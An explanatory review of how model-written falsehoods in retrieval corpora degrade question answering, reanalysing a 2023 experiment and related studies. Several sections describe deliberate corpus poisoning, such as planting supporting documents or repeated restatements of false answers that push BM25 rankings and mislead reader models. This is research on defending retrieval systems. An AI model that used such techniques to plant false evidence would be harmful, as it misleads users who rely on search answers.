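# Hallucinated text in retrieval corpora and its effect on question answering

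## How can a model's mistake end up in a search result and then in an answer?

A retrieval corpus is a collection of documents that a search system draws from, such as the web, Wikipedia, a company's files or the notes that an AI agent keeps for later use. Hallucinated text in a corpus is false or unsupported text that a language model wrote by mistake. Many chatbots and search engines look things up in such a collection before they answer, so one model can use another's mistake as evidence without anyone intending it.

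### Why a fluent model writes falsehoods

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model produces without being asked to make something up. A model that invents a spa town for a travel guide is hallucinating, but one that invents the town for a novelist is writing fiction as requested. Definitions vary slightly. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), for example, also counts logical contradictions.

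The basic cause of these mistakes is how models produce text. Druck and Smith (2026) explain in *RAG Collapse* that at each step a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Training makes plausible text more probable, and plausible text is often but not always true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that when the model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still fluent and looks confident.

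In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

Their explanation goes through a simpler task, that of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can double as a sorter (call a statement valid if its probability is above some threshold), and the two kinds of mistake turn out to have a mathematical link:

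error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for a person whom the training text never mentions, sorting valid dates from erroneous ones can be little better than guessing at random, with an error rate near one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If δ is small too, the bound is close to 1, and nearly every date the model writes for such people will be wrong. A related result covers facts that the training text mentions exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has had only its first round of training should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Both results hold even if the training text contains no errors.

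A model could avoid making mistakes by always answering "I don't know", and later training could in principle teach it to do so only when appropriate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune models to such tests train them to guess. It remains unclear how much of the problem can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, but also evidence that larger models have fairly reliable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

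### How a system looks up an answer

A question answering system that uses retrieval has two parts, a retriever and a reader. The retriever picks and ranks passages from the corpus for a given question, and the reader, usually a language model, writes the answer from those passages. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of polluted corpora, used a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million 100-word passages and gave the reader only 10 or 100 of them.

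BM25, the traditional ranking formula, scores a passage by the question words it contains. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages, which would otherwise match more often just because they contain more words.

A dense retriever compares learned numerical representations instead. A neural network turns the question into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the same network or a second one does this for each passage. The retriever scores each passage by the inner product of the two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding up the results, as *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) describes. This lets "thermal pool" match "hot spring" even though they share no words. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*,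 Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) found that the first twenty passages included one with the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often with their dense retriever than with a strong BM25 system. By the usual convention, a passage counts as relevant if it contains the words of the answer, even if the rest of the passage is inaccurate.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves passages and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined what a model had stored in training with text it could look up. This produced more specific and more factual writing than a comparable model without the lookup. The term now also covers chatbots that decide when to search the web and which results to read. Developers adopted RAG partly to reduce hallucination,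 but it works less well when the retrieved documents contain hallucinations.

Researchers mostly measure the damage with exact match (EM), the percentage of questions for which the system's answer matches one on a list of accepted answers. For one test question, about the minimum COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness that would have satisfied Anthony Fauci in June 2020, the accepted answers include "70 percent" and "70 to 75" but not "50 percent". The measure is strict, because a correct answer is marked wrong if its wording isn't on the list, but it is easy to compute and hard to dispute.

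### One false claim in five stages

An Australian tour company's Tasmania Tours website carried an AI-generated blog post that recommended "Weldborough Hot Springs" as a peaceful spot in the forests of north-east Tasmania. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, reported for CNN that Weldborough is a real town but has no hot springs. The first stage in how such a claim reaches an answer is that a model writes it. To do so, the model must lack the fact and produce something specific anyway.

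Next, someone has to publish or store the text without catching the error. The company had outsourced its marketing, and its owner, who normally reviewed each post, was out of the country when this one went up. In September tourists began to ask the owner of the Weldborough Hotel about the springs. The hotel got a couple of calls at first, then about five a day, and visitors turned up to look for the springs. In a company's shared files or an agent's memory there may be no check at all, because saving a draft puts it in the corpus. Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, add that a long, thorough article used to take time and effort to write, which gave readers some reason to trust it. That reason is much weaker now that an article takes almost no effort to produce.

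Ralphs reported on misled tourists, not misled chatbots, so the rest of this example is supposition, though other cases show that it happens. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search about hot springs near Weldborough. The third stage is ranking, where the blog post has to be among the handful of passages that go to the reader. BM25 would rank it high, since it contains all the important words of the question and "Weldborough" is a rare one. A dense retriever would probably rank it high too, because it closely matches the question's topic. Neither score measures whether the post is true. Invented things also have an advantage over distorted ones, because nobody writes a page denying the existence of springs that nobody has heard of. The false page therefore has little competition until someone debunks it.

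At the fourth stage, the reader model uses the claim in its answer. It may not do so if another passage contradicts the post or if what the model learned in training outweighs it, but often neither happens. In 2023 Daniel Griffin posted claims that chatbots had made up about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with a notice that they were untrue. According to TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard still repeated them as fact and did not indicate to users that a language model had written them.

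In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes checking a Texas businessman's companies for ProPublica and finding the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, which claimed 850 employees and six storage hubs around the world. The phone numbers were dead, the executives had left no trace online, and the site's code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder. Yet Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, presented the firm as genuine and listed it among the notable recent winners of an industry award, according to the version that Techdirt (2026) republished. The company legally exists, but everything on its site appears to be fiction. It is hard to tell whether the site was placeholder text or a front, so this is a less clear example of an accident than the hot springs, but the text gets from the page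 to the answer by the same route in either case.

When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked several current chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, multiple chatbots repeated the misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. Those claims did not all come from language models, so the test shows whether chatbots repeat false claims, not where the claims began.

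The model that answers from retrieved pages can also add errors. Mitra and colleagues compare this to the children's game of telephone: a model summarises accurate pages but gets a detail wrong, and users seldom click through to check. The new error can then reach search results and later answers in the same way, now with citations to respectable sources.

Finally, someone publishes the answer. Suppose a travel writer copies the chatbot's reply into a new article. The corpus now holds two pages that support the claim about the springs, and they appear to be independent sources. If the same model later retrieves a page that it wrote from its own earlier answer, that page is a self-authored reference, and the system has entered a self-contamination loop. This stage requires that nobody traces the claim to its source. The person who asked about hot springs was already misinformed at the previous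 stage, so the mistake can do harm without being republished, though it needs republication to spread.

A false claim reaches a user if someone publishes it, the retriever ranks it highly, and the answering model adopts it. The overall chance is the product of the chances of each step given the ones before it, so a low chance at any step keeps the overall chance low. For example, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, filled two-thirds of a document pool with text that a model had written and then deliberately falsified. BM25 gave those documents 19% of the top ten places, but they made up only 0.5% of what the answering model cited. That is reassuring, but only about one answering model and one style of falsehood. Even a small chance produces many wrong answers when it applies to a very large number of pages.

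### Poisoning and model collapse

Yu and colleagues falsified their documents on purpose, so their test imitates poisoning, in which someone plants false text in a corpus to make a system give a wrong answer. Poisoned and hallucinated documents differ in intent, but they take the same route from the second stage on, and a retriever can't tell them apart by intent. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* covered both cases by changing the instruction given to the model. In its GenRead setting, the researchers asked a model for a background document on each question and added the result, whether true or false. In another setting, they supplied a false answer and asked for a document to support it. In a third, they had the model restate the false answer in ten ways, to sway a machine rather than a person.

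An attacker who poisons a corpus chooses the question to target, the false claim and its wording, and can try again when a defence works, whereas a hallucination has no target. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats hallucination as mainly a reliability problem rather than a security one. Results from poisoning experiments are still useful here, but more as an indication of how much harm false text can do than as an estimate of the harm hallucinations do.

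Model collapse is a different process, which happens in training. Developers train a model on text that earlier models wrote, then train the next model on that model's output. Over the generations, the text loses variety and drifts away from the human original. Druck and Smith illustrate this with a die. If you roll it ten times without getting a 2, then reweight it to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again. In ten rolls of a fair die, at least one face fails to appear almost three-quarters of the time. A model's training text is also a finite sample, and rare content tends to disappear from it first.

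Contaminating a retrieval corpus changes the documents but not the model. If the tour company's post disappears from the index, it stops influencing later lookups, unless copies remain. Contamination can also take effect much faster this way than through training. A single page is a tiny part of a training set, but it may be one of ten passages given to a reader on the day a search engine indexes it. The terminology can obscure this distinction, because "retrieval collapse" in Yu and colleagues' paper and "RAG collapse" in Druck and Smith's both refer to what happens when systems retrieve model-written text, without any retraining.

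### Model-written text can be true

Text written by a model is not necessarily false. Before falsifying any text, Yu and colleagues collected the top ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions and had a small model combine some of those pages into new articles, much as a content farm would. A stronger model then checked every document against a reference answer and marked 66.8% of the model-written articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the original web pages.

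A web page that fails the check isn't necessarily wrong, since it can presumably fail just by not containing the answer. An article built from several search results has more chances to include it. The model that wrote these articles also had sources to draw on, unlike a model that works from memory. Even so, a filter that removed all model-written text would have removed the better half of that collection. Of the deliberately falsified documents, 38.4% also passed, perhaps because the falsification often changed a detail the question didn't ask about.

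A model-written page can also contain both true and false statements. When GPT-3.5 wrote a background document for the question about Fauci and vaccines, it falsely stated that he would be satisfied with 50% effectiveness, but then called 70 to 75% ideal, a range that contains the accepted answer. The answer the user gets depends on which statement the reader picks up. A count of model-written pages on the web therefore shows how much such text is in circulation, but not its error rate, which has to be measured separately.

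## How much accuracy did hallucinated documents cost in the first experiment?

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, by Yikang Pan, Liangming Pan and four co-authors, reports the first experiment to measure how hallucinated text affects question answering. GPT-3.5 wrote a background document for each of 3,034 questions, including the muddled one about Fauci and vaccines. The researchers added these documents to the corpora that several systems searched, then checked how many more questions the systems got wrong. On questions about Wikipedia topics, three of the four systems lost about two percentage points of exact match and the other lost nothing. On questions about COVID-19 news, the losses ranged from 3 to 13 points.

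These figures come from a December 2023 paper that used documents generated by text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since retired. But nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with newer models, so it still matters how the experiment worked and how reliable its numbers are.

### One document per question

The GenRead prompt was "Generate a background document to answer the following question:", followed only by the question. The name comes from a 2022 method that used such documents to help answer questions. For the vaccine question, the printed version of the prompt specifies a document "from the news". GPT-3.5 received no sources or examples, so it could draw only on its training.

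In the vaccine document, the model justified its false figure of 50% by claiming that Fauci thought the goal realistic because many earlier vaccines had reached that level. A genuine article might contain a similar sentence, so a reader can't tell from the wording that the figure is a guess.

The researchers used two sets of questions. NQ-1500 is a random sample of 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, a standard benchmark with answers in Wikipedia. For these, the systems searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. CovidNews has 1,534 questions about the pandemic, which the researchers selected by keyword and date from a larger set of questions on news articles. All concern 2020, because GPT-3.5 had little information about later events. For these, the systems searched a collection of news articles split into 3.3 million passages of 100 words.

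Cut into passages of the same length, the GenRead documents added about 4,100 passages (0.02%) to the 21 million from Wikipedia and about 4,500 (0.1%) to the news corpus. That is nearly three passages for each question.

Four systems then answered the questions, one for each pairing of two retrievers with two readers. The retrievers were BM25 and DPR, a dense retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues in 2020. One reader was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which processes passages separately and then combines them as it writes the answer. It received the top 100 passages. The other reader was GPT-3.5 itself, which received only the top ten because of its input length limit. The researchers used existing versions of the retrievers and FiD without retraining them, so any large change in the scores must come from the added text.

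| Questions | Retriever + reader | EM, clean corpus | EM, GenRead documents added | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-1500 | DPR + FiD | 49.73 | 47.40 | −2.33 | −5% |
| NQ-1500 | BM25 + FiD | 41.20 | 39.27 | −1.93 | −5% |
| NQ-1500 | DPR + GPT-3.5 | 37.13 | 35.07 | −2.06 | −6% |
| NQ-1500 | BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 28.20 | 28.33 | +0.13 | 0% |
| CovidNews | DPR + FiD | 23.60 | 20.14 | −3.46 | −15% |
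| CovidNews | BM25 + FiD | 29.01 | 18.93 | −10.08 | −35% |
| CovidNews | DPR + GPT-3.5 | 20.47 | 16.75 | −3.72 | −18% |
| CovidNews | BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 32.59 | 19.80 | −12.79 | −39% |

The bottom row shows the worst case. Exact match fell from 32.59 to 19.80, a loss of 12.79 points, or 39% of the original score. The system answered about 500 of the 1,534 questions correctly before the hallucinated documents were added and about 304 afterwards.

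DPR with GPT-3.5 lost 3.7 points on news, or 18% of its starting score, and DPR with FiD lost 2.3 points on Wikipedia questions, or 5%. The relative losses are further apart than the losses in points because the same drop in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

On NQ-1500, three of the systems answered 29 to 35 fewer of the 1,500 questions correctly, and the fourth answered two more correctly. The gain of two is surely noise. The losses are probably real, since three systems had losses of similar size, but the paper gives no margins of error. All the systems also searched the same batch of documents, and a second batch from the same prompt might have given somewhat different numbers.

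The researchers report losses of 5% on NQ-1500 and 15% on CovidNews for DPR with FiD, which they call the best-performing model. It was the best on NQ-1500, but on CovidNews BM25 with GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the clean corpus by a wide margin and then lost 39%. The 15% loss was the smallest of any system on CovidNews. DPR and FiD were both trained on Natural Questions, which may be why they did so well on Wikipedia and so much worse on news, whereas BM25 needs no training. Adding the GenRead documents to the news corpus eliminated BM25's advantage. The clean scores had ranged over 12 points, but the polluted ones were all within 3.4 points of each other, with DPR and FiD narrowly on top.

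### Where the "87%" comes from

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* reports a degradation of "up to 87%" in its abstract. That figure comes from one of the three settings in which the researchers planted false text on purpose, so it doesn't measure the effect of hallucinations.

For these settings, they first asked GPT-3.5 for a short, plausible, false answer to each question. They did this five times and picked at random an answer that did not match any accepted one. For the vaccine question they ended up with "50 percent", the same figure that appears in the GenRead document. The three settings differ in what the model then did with the false answer:

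- In CtrlGen, it wrote a background document in support of the false answer.
- In Revise, it took a real article and changed as few details as possible to make it fit. A report on a Johnson & Johnson vaccine trial kept its overall form, but a success rate of 98% became 50%, and Fauci's hopes came down to the same number.
- In Reit, it restated the false answer in ten different ways.

The 87% drop came from Reit, which cut the accuracy of BM25 with GPT-3.5 on NQ-1500 from 28.20 to 3.53. Every restatement repeats most of the words in the question, so BM25 put at least one such passage in the top ten for 97% of the questions. A person would find the text odd, but the reader model mostly gave the answer that the passages kept repeating.

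The other two deliberate settings lowered accuracy on NQ-1500 by between 14% and 32%, while GenRead lowered it by at most 6%. On Wikipedia topics, deliberately false text therefore did far more harm than text that was only occasionally false.

The pattern is less clear in the news results, where GenRead lowered scores more than Revise did when BM25 was the retriever. FiD scored 18.93 with the GenRead documents and 23.13 with the revised articles, and GPT-3.5 scored 19.80 and 24.67. More frequent retrieval doesn't explain the difference, because BM25 put a GenRead passage in the top ten for only 49% of the news questions, compared with 61% for a revised passage.

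The most likely reason is that the researchers kept the original articles in the corpus when they added the revised ones. The two are nearly identical, so a search that finds the revised article will often find the original too, and the reader then receives the true figure along with the false one. GenRead documents have no originals, and they were also longer, averaging nearly three passages against fewer than two for revised articles, so they could take up more of the ten places. The paper does not test either explanation. With DPR, however, Revise did slightly more harm than GenRead.

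The researchers also tested whether people could spot the planted text. Three college students rated 50 CtrlGen documents and 50 Wikipedia passages by how likely a machine was to have written them. They were right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They improved in the second half, so someone who sees only one document may do worse. The test was small and measured whether people could judge authorship rather than truth, but it suggests that a quick read before publication won't catch much.

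### Why news suffered more

Both retrievers picked up GenRead documents less often on the news questions than on the Wikipedia questions. DPR put at least one GenRead passage in the top ten for 25% of the news questions and 63% of the Wikipedia questions, and BM25 did so for 49% and 58%. So the extra damage on news must have come after retrieval, from the content of the GenRead passages or from the rest of the reader's input.

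The net number of correct answers lost per 100 affected questions is roughly the points each system lost divided by the share of questions for which its reader received a generated passage. GPT-3.5 received the top ten passages and FiD the top 100. The last column gives the same figure for CtrlGen, where the model always wrote text supporting a false answer.

| Questions | Retriever + reader | Questions with a GenRead passage | Lost per 100 such questions, GenRead | Lost per 100 such questions, CtrlGen |
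|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-1500 | DPR + FiD | 93% | 3 | 9 |
| NQ-1500 | BM25 + FiD | 83% | 2 | 15 |
| NQ-1500 | DPR + GPT-3.5 | 63% | 3 | 14 |
| NQ-1500 | BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 58% | 0 | 19 |
| CovidNews | DPR + FiD | 49% | 7 | 20 |
| CovidNews | BM25 + FiD | 65% | 15 | 18 |
| CovidNews | DPR + GPT-3.5 | 25% | 15 | 36 |
| CovidNews | BM25 + GPT-3.5 | 49% | 26 | 25 |

On Wikipedia questions, a GenRead document that reached the reader lowered accuracy by at most about a quarter as much as a deliberately false one. On news questions with BM25, it lowered accuracy by about as much as a deliberately false one.

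The researchers offer two explanations for the difference between the question sets, and both are probably right. One is that good evidence was scarcer in the news corpus, so the added text had less competition. They used DPR to retrieve 100 passages per question from the clean corpora and checked which ones contained an accepted answer. DPR found at least one such passage for 82.7% of Wikipedia questions, with 17 mentions of the answer on average, but for only 57.8% of news questions, with 12 mentions on average. The first useful passage also came later for news questions, at rank 18 on average instead of rank 8. A reader given only ten passages will often get no useful one, and a hallucinated document may then be the only text it has that gives a specific answer.

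This evidence is incomplete because the researchers measured only what DPR could find. DPR was the weaker retriever on news, so some of the shortage may be due to DPR rather than the corpus. There are no such figures for BM25, which had the largest losses.

The other explanation is that GPT-3.5 had learned less about the news. The researchers suggest that it was trained heavily on Wikipedia and so reproduced encyclopedic facts more reliably than details from one year's reporting. That would fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models hallucinate most on facts that seldom appear in their training text. The researchers did not check whether the documents were true, but the table gives some indirect support. If thin evidence alone explained the greater harm on news questions, it should have increased by about the same factor for deliberately false documents and GenRead documents. Deliberately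 false documents became up to two and a half times as harmful, while GenRead documents became roughly three to seven times as harmful in the three systems where they had done any harm on Wikipedia questions. The simplest explanation for the difference is that more of the GenRead documents were false on news questions.

The calculation is crude. In one cell of the table, DPR with GPT-3.5 lost 36 correct answers per 100 news questions for which it retrieved a CtrlGen passage, although it had answered only 20% of all news questions correctly on the clean corpus. The affected questions must have been ones that this system was unusually good at, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The retrieval rates also measure only whether at least one generated passage was retrieved, not how many were or how high they ranked. I trust the broad pattern in the table but not the exact ratios.

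The retrieval rates help to explain the difference between the two retrievers. On news, BM25 passed a GenRead document to GPT-3.5 about twice as often as DPR did, and the BM25 systems lost 10 to 13 points while the DPR systems lost 3 to 4. The prompt contained the question, so the generated document tended to reuse the question's words, which BM25 would naturally favour.

### What the design can and cannot tell

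The most important feature of the experiment is that every test question got its own hallucinated document, so the 0.02% share is a misleading measure of exposure. If you drew ten passages at random from the polluted Wikipedia corpus, you would get a GenRead passage about once in 500 tries. DPR returned one in its top ten for 63% of the questions, because each question had a document written on its exact subject. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a web with 0.02% hallucinated text would reduce search systems' accuracy by 5%.

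*Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by four of the same researchers, suggests that fake passages reduce accuracy much more when they target the answers. It used a corpus of one million Wikipedia paragraphs and questions from SQuAD, another standard benchmark. In one test, a small language model made fake versions of the paragraphs the questions were based on, swapping names, places and dates without knowing the questions. Adding about 18,000 of these fakes lowered the best reader's exact-match score from 62.30 to 48.74. In another test, the model replaced the answers themselves, and about 10,000 fakes lowered the score to 29.52, more than twice the drop with roughly half as many passages. Even the fakes in the first test were rewrites of paragraphs that contained the answers, so hallucinations on unrelated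 subjects would presumably reduce accuracy much less.

Tailored documents are still a plausible model of the web. Publishers write pages to match what people search for, and more and more of them use a language model to do it. A popular question may attract dozens of such pages rather than one. The danger is probably lower than in the GenRead setting for questions nobody else has asked, but it may be higher for common ones.

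A second weakness is that the researchers didn't sort the generated documents into true and false. They label a question "poisoned" if at least one generated passage is among those retrieved. The label suits the deliberate settings, but a GenRead document may be correct. DPR retrieved GPT-3.5's writing for 63% of Wikipedia questions, but it must have retrieved GPT-3.5's mistakes less often, by an unknown amount.

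The accuracy figures have the same problem. Each one is a net result:

change in EM = share of questions that went from wrong to right − share that went from right to wrong

BM25 with GPT-3.5 answered two more NQ-1500 questions correctly with the hallucinated documents in the corpus. The documents may have hardly affected its answers, or they may have fixed 100 and spoiled 98. Some cancelling out is likely, because this system had the lowest clean score on those questions and so had the most to gain from a correct document. The losses in the table are net of any improved answers, so they are a lower limit on the harm that false documents did, at least if exact match is a fair measure of it.

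Scoring answers against an accepted list may not be entirely fair, because an added document can lead a reader to word a correct answer in a way that isn't on the list. The paper has no separate count of such cases. They are unlikely to explain a loss of 13 points, but they could matter for a loss of two.

In half of the table, GPT-3.5 both wrote the hallucinated documents and read them to answer questions. On news, its relative loss was about four percentage points larger than FiD's with either retriever. One possible reason is that a model that writes a wrong date from memory can hardly use that memory to correct the document later. But GPT-3.5 also read ten passages where FiD read a hundred, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

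The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other systems or text generators. They tried several defences, but tested the main ones only against the deliberate settings.

### Has anyone repeated it?

The GenRead test would be cheap to run again. At the time, a 200-word document cost between one and four US cents to generate, so the whole set must have cost about a hundred dollars. Several studies from 2024 to 2026 nearly repeat the test, but each changes something essential.

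Some experiments use deliberately false text. In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five readers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, on 700 multiple-choice exam questions. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, turned exam items into short reference articles and then corrupted the articles as instructed, for example by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. The smallest reader, Llama 3.1 8B, got 42.3% of the questions right with no articles, 98.6% with the correct ones and 27% with factually corrupted ones. False passages can still greatly reduce accuracy, at least for a small model. But because every article in the factual corruption test was deliberately false, the result doesn't show how often a current model would write a false article by accident. The articles were also tailored to the exam items, as in the 2023 experiment.

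*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on how hard it is to verify misinformation written by models, uses the name GenRead in a different sense. There it refers to a prompt that asks for an article of 200 to 400 words with dates, names, statistics and a "credible-sounding publication or organization" as the source. A model without sources can hardly meet those demands without making things up, so the benchmark classifies the prompt as fabrication. The prompt is meant to produce articles for testing, and it does not show how answers change when such articles enter a corpus.

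The most similar experiment with a recent model as the writer is by Yu and colleagues, who used GPT-5-nano both to write articles and to answer questions. As model-written articles grew to two-thirds of the pool, accuracy changed little, going from 68.2% to 67.7% when BM25 ranked the documents and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model ranked them. However, GPT-5-nano synthesized those articles from pages from Google, whereas GPT-3.5 had worked from memory. For their other pool, the researchers had the model draft articles without those pages, but then falsified the drafts in a second step before adding them to the corpus. The unfalsified drafts would have been much closer to GenRead documents, but the paper reports no results for them.

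Other studies have examined effects over time. *Spiral of Silence* (2024) added model-written text to a corpus step by step and tracked the immediate and longer-term effects. Druck and Smith simulated systems that retrieve their own earlier articles.

The researchers released their documents, so anyone could easily repeat part of the experiment with a 2026 reader model. That would show whether newer readers are less affected by GPT-3.5's mistakes. Measuring how much a current model's mistakes reduce accuracy would require generating new documents and probably writing new questions. Natural Questions has been public for years, and the events of 2020 are no longer recent, so a current model may well have had many of the answers in its training data. It would then make fewer mistakes on these questions than on the ones people are asking today.

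## Does model-written text always make answers worse?

Model-written text does not always make answers worse. Documents generated with the GenRead prompt lowered some systems' scores by up to 13 points in 2023, but the prompt came from a method that had raised accuracy in 2022. Whether such documents help depends on how often they are false and on whether the system would have answered correctly without them.

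### Writing a document instead of looking one up

In *Generate rather than Retrieve*, Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022) replaced the retriever with InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They prompted the model to write a background document for each question, then gave it that document and asked for the answer.

The model received no new information, yet its exact-match score rose from 20.9 to 28.0 on Natural Questions, from 18.6 to 24.6 on WebQuestions (based on Google's search suggestions) and from 57.5 to 59.0 on TriviaQA (from quiz websites). The average gain is 4.9 points, although the text of the paper gives 6.9. On Natural Questions, the generated document was almost as useful as Google's results, which scored 28.8. Wikipedia text retrieved by BM25 scored 19.7, slightly worse than no document.

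The researchers argue that writing a document brings out more of what the model knows because it is closer to the model's original training than giving a bare answer. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, now do something similar by default. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hard factual questions. Its accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when they replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated over and over. Some of the benefit therefore comes from extra computation rather than from the content of the reasoning.

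The content of the reasoning also helped. With reasoning switched off, giving the model a short list of facts from its earlier reasoning recovered most of the gain. But reasoning that contained false facts led to false answers more often. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that a model has stored but only 5 to 15% of those it hasn't. A generated document should therefore help most with facts that the model writing it knows but can't easily produce.

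Yu, Iter and colleagues also trained a separate reader, a three-billion-parameter version of Fusion-in-Decoder, for each benchmark. These are its exact-match scores:

| Documents given to the reader | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that DPR retrieved from Wikipedia | 66.3 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| Ten that InstructGPT wrote | 71.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Retrieved and generated documents combined | 74.3 | 56.2 | 54.0 |

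Generated documents alone did worse than retrieved ones on Natural Questions. *Generate rather than Retrieve* attributes this mostly to questions whose answers change over time, which make up about 16.5% of that benchmark. Combining generated and retrieved documents gave the highest score on all three benchmarks, and the extra text doesn't seem to be the reason. Accuracy still went up in another test that replaced ten retrieved documents with ten generated ones, keeping the total the same.

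Adding generated documents raised scores on Natural Questions by four points in 2022, but in 2023 it lowered the scores of three of four systems by about two points on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that the 2022 reader was trained on generated documents with known answers, so it could learn how far to rely on them, while the 2023 readers had no such training. The 2022 reader also received ten generated documents per question, from prompts with different examples, so the other nine could offset a mistake in one. Neither paper tests these explanations.

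Generated text can also be easier to use. For a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, DPR retrieved a passage that mentioned a festival at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, while InstructGPT generated a document that directly stated that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia. On TriviaQA questions for which both kinds of document contained the answer, the reader model got 86.8% right from generated documents and 80.2% from retrieved ones. The difference on Natural Questions was less than one percentage point.

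### How many false documents are too many?

A simple formula shows how the gains and losses add up. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Suppose someone adds one generated document per question to a corpus, and let

- p be the chance that the retriever passes the document to the reader,
- e be the share of these documents that are false,
- A be the system's accuracy without them,
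- t be the chance that a true document corrects a wrong answer,
- f be the chance that a false document spoils a right answer.

Then

change in accuracy = p × [(1 − e)(1 − A)t − eAf]

If p = 0.6, A = 0.5, t = 0.2, f = 0.4 and e = 0.4, then 600 of every 1,000 questions get a generated document, of which 360 are true and 240 false. Half of the true documents go to questions the system was getting wrong, and they correct a fifth of those, a gain of 36 answers. Half of the false documents go to questions it was getting right, and they spoil 40% of those, a loss of 48. The net loss is 12 answers, or 1.2 percentage points.

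The gain and loss cancel out when

e = (1 − A)t / [(1 − A)t + Af]

With these numbers, the break-even share of false documents is one third. It doesn't depend on p, so retrieving the documents more often makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. The other values matter a lot:

| Accuracy without the documents (A) | t | f | Break-even share of false documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 54% |
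| 50% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% |

A more accurate system has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, so it can tolerate fewer false documents.

Nobody seems to have measured t and f for hallucinated documents. The closest thing to an estimate of f comes from a small test with deliberately false passages. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly without retrieval and gave it three passages for each. With three false passages, it got 42 wrong, which suggests an f of 0.57. But it also got 28 wrong with three Wikipedia passages, probably because some of them didn't contain the answer. When one of the Wikipedia passages was replaced with a false one, it got only three more wrong. So f could be as low as 0.05 for a single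 false passage among better ones, though a difference of three answers out of 74 is too small to give a reliable estimate.

The evidence on e is slightly better. The first document that InstructGPT wrote with the researchers' best prompts contained an accepted answer for 70% of TriviaQA questions and 48% of Natural Questions. DPR's top passage contained one for 53% and 45%. A document without an accepted answer isn't necessarily false, and when the researchers checked 100 Natural Questions examples by hand, they found faulty or incomplete answer lists for 29. The shares of documents without an accepted answer, 30% and 52%, are therefore rough upper estimates of e for a 2022 model. If the break-even value is about a third, these documents would probably help on TriviaQA and could easily do harm on Natural Questions.

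A larger or newer model should have a lower e on these benchmarks. Of the four InstructGPT sizes the researchers tried, only the largest wrote documents that helped the reader more than DPR's passages did.

### Mistakes on questions the system already misses

The formula assumes that false documents are equally common for all questions, but a model writes more of them for hard questions. The answering system often gets those questions wrong anyway, and a false document can't lower accuracy on a question the system would have gotten wrong without it.

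Suppose that 40% of the documents are still false overall, but the share is 60% for questions the system misses and 20% for those it gets right. The loss of 1.2 points then disappears. With shares of 70% and 10%, the loss becomes a gain of 0.6 points. Concentrating false documents on the missed questions also leaves more of the true documents on questions the system already gets right, where they aren't needed, so it reduces the harm only if f is larger than t.

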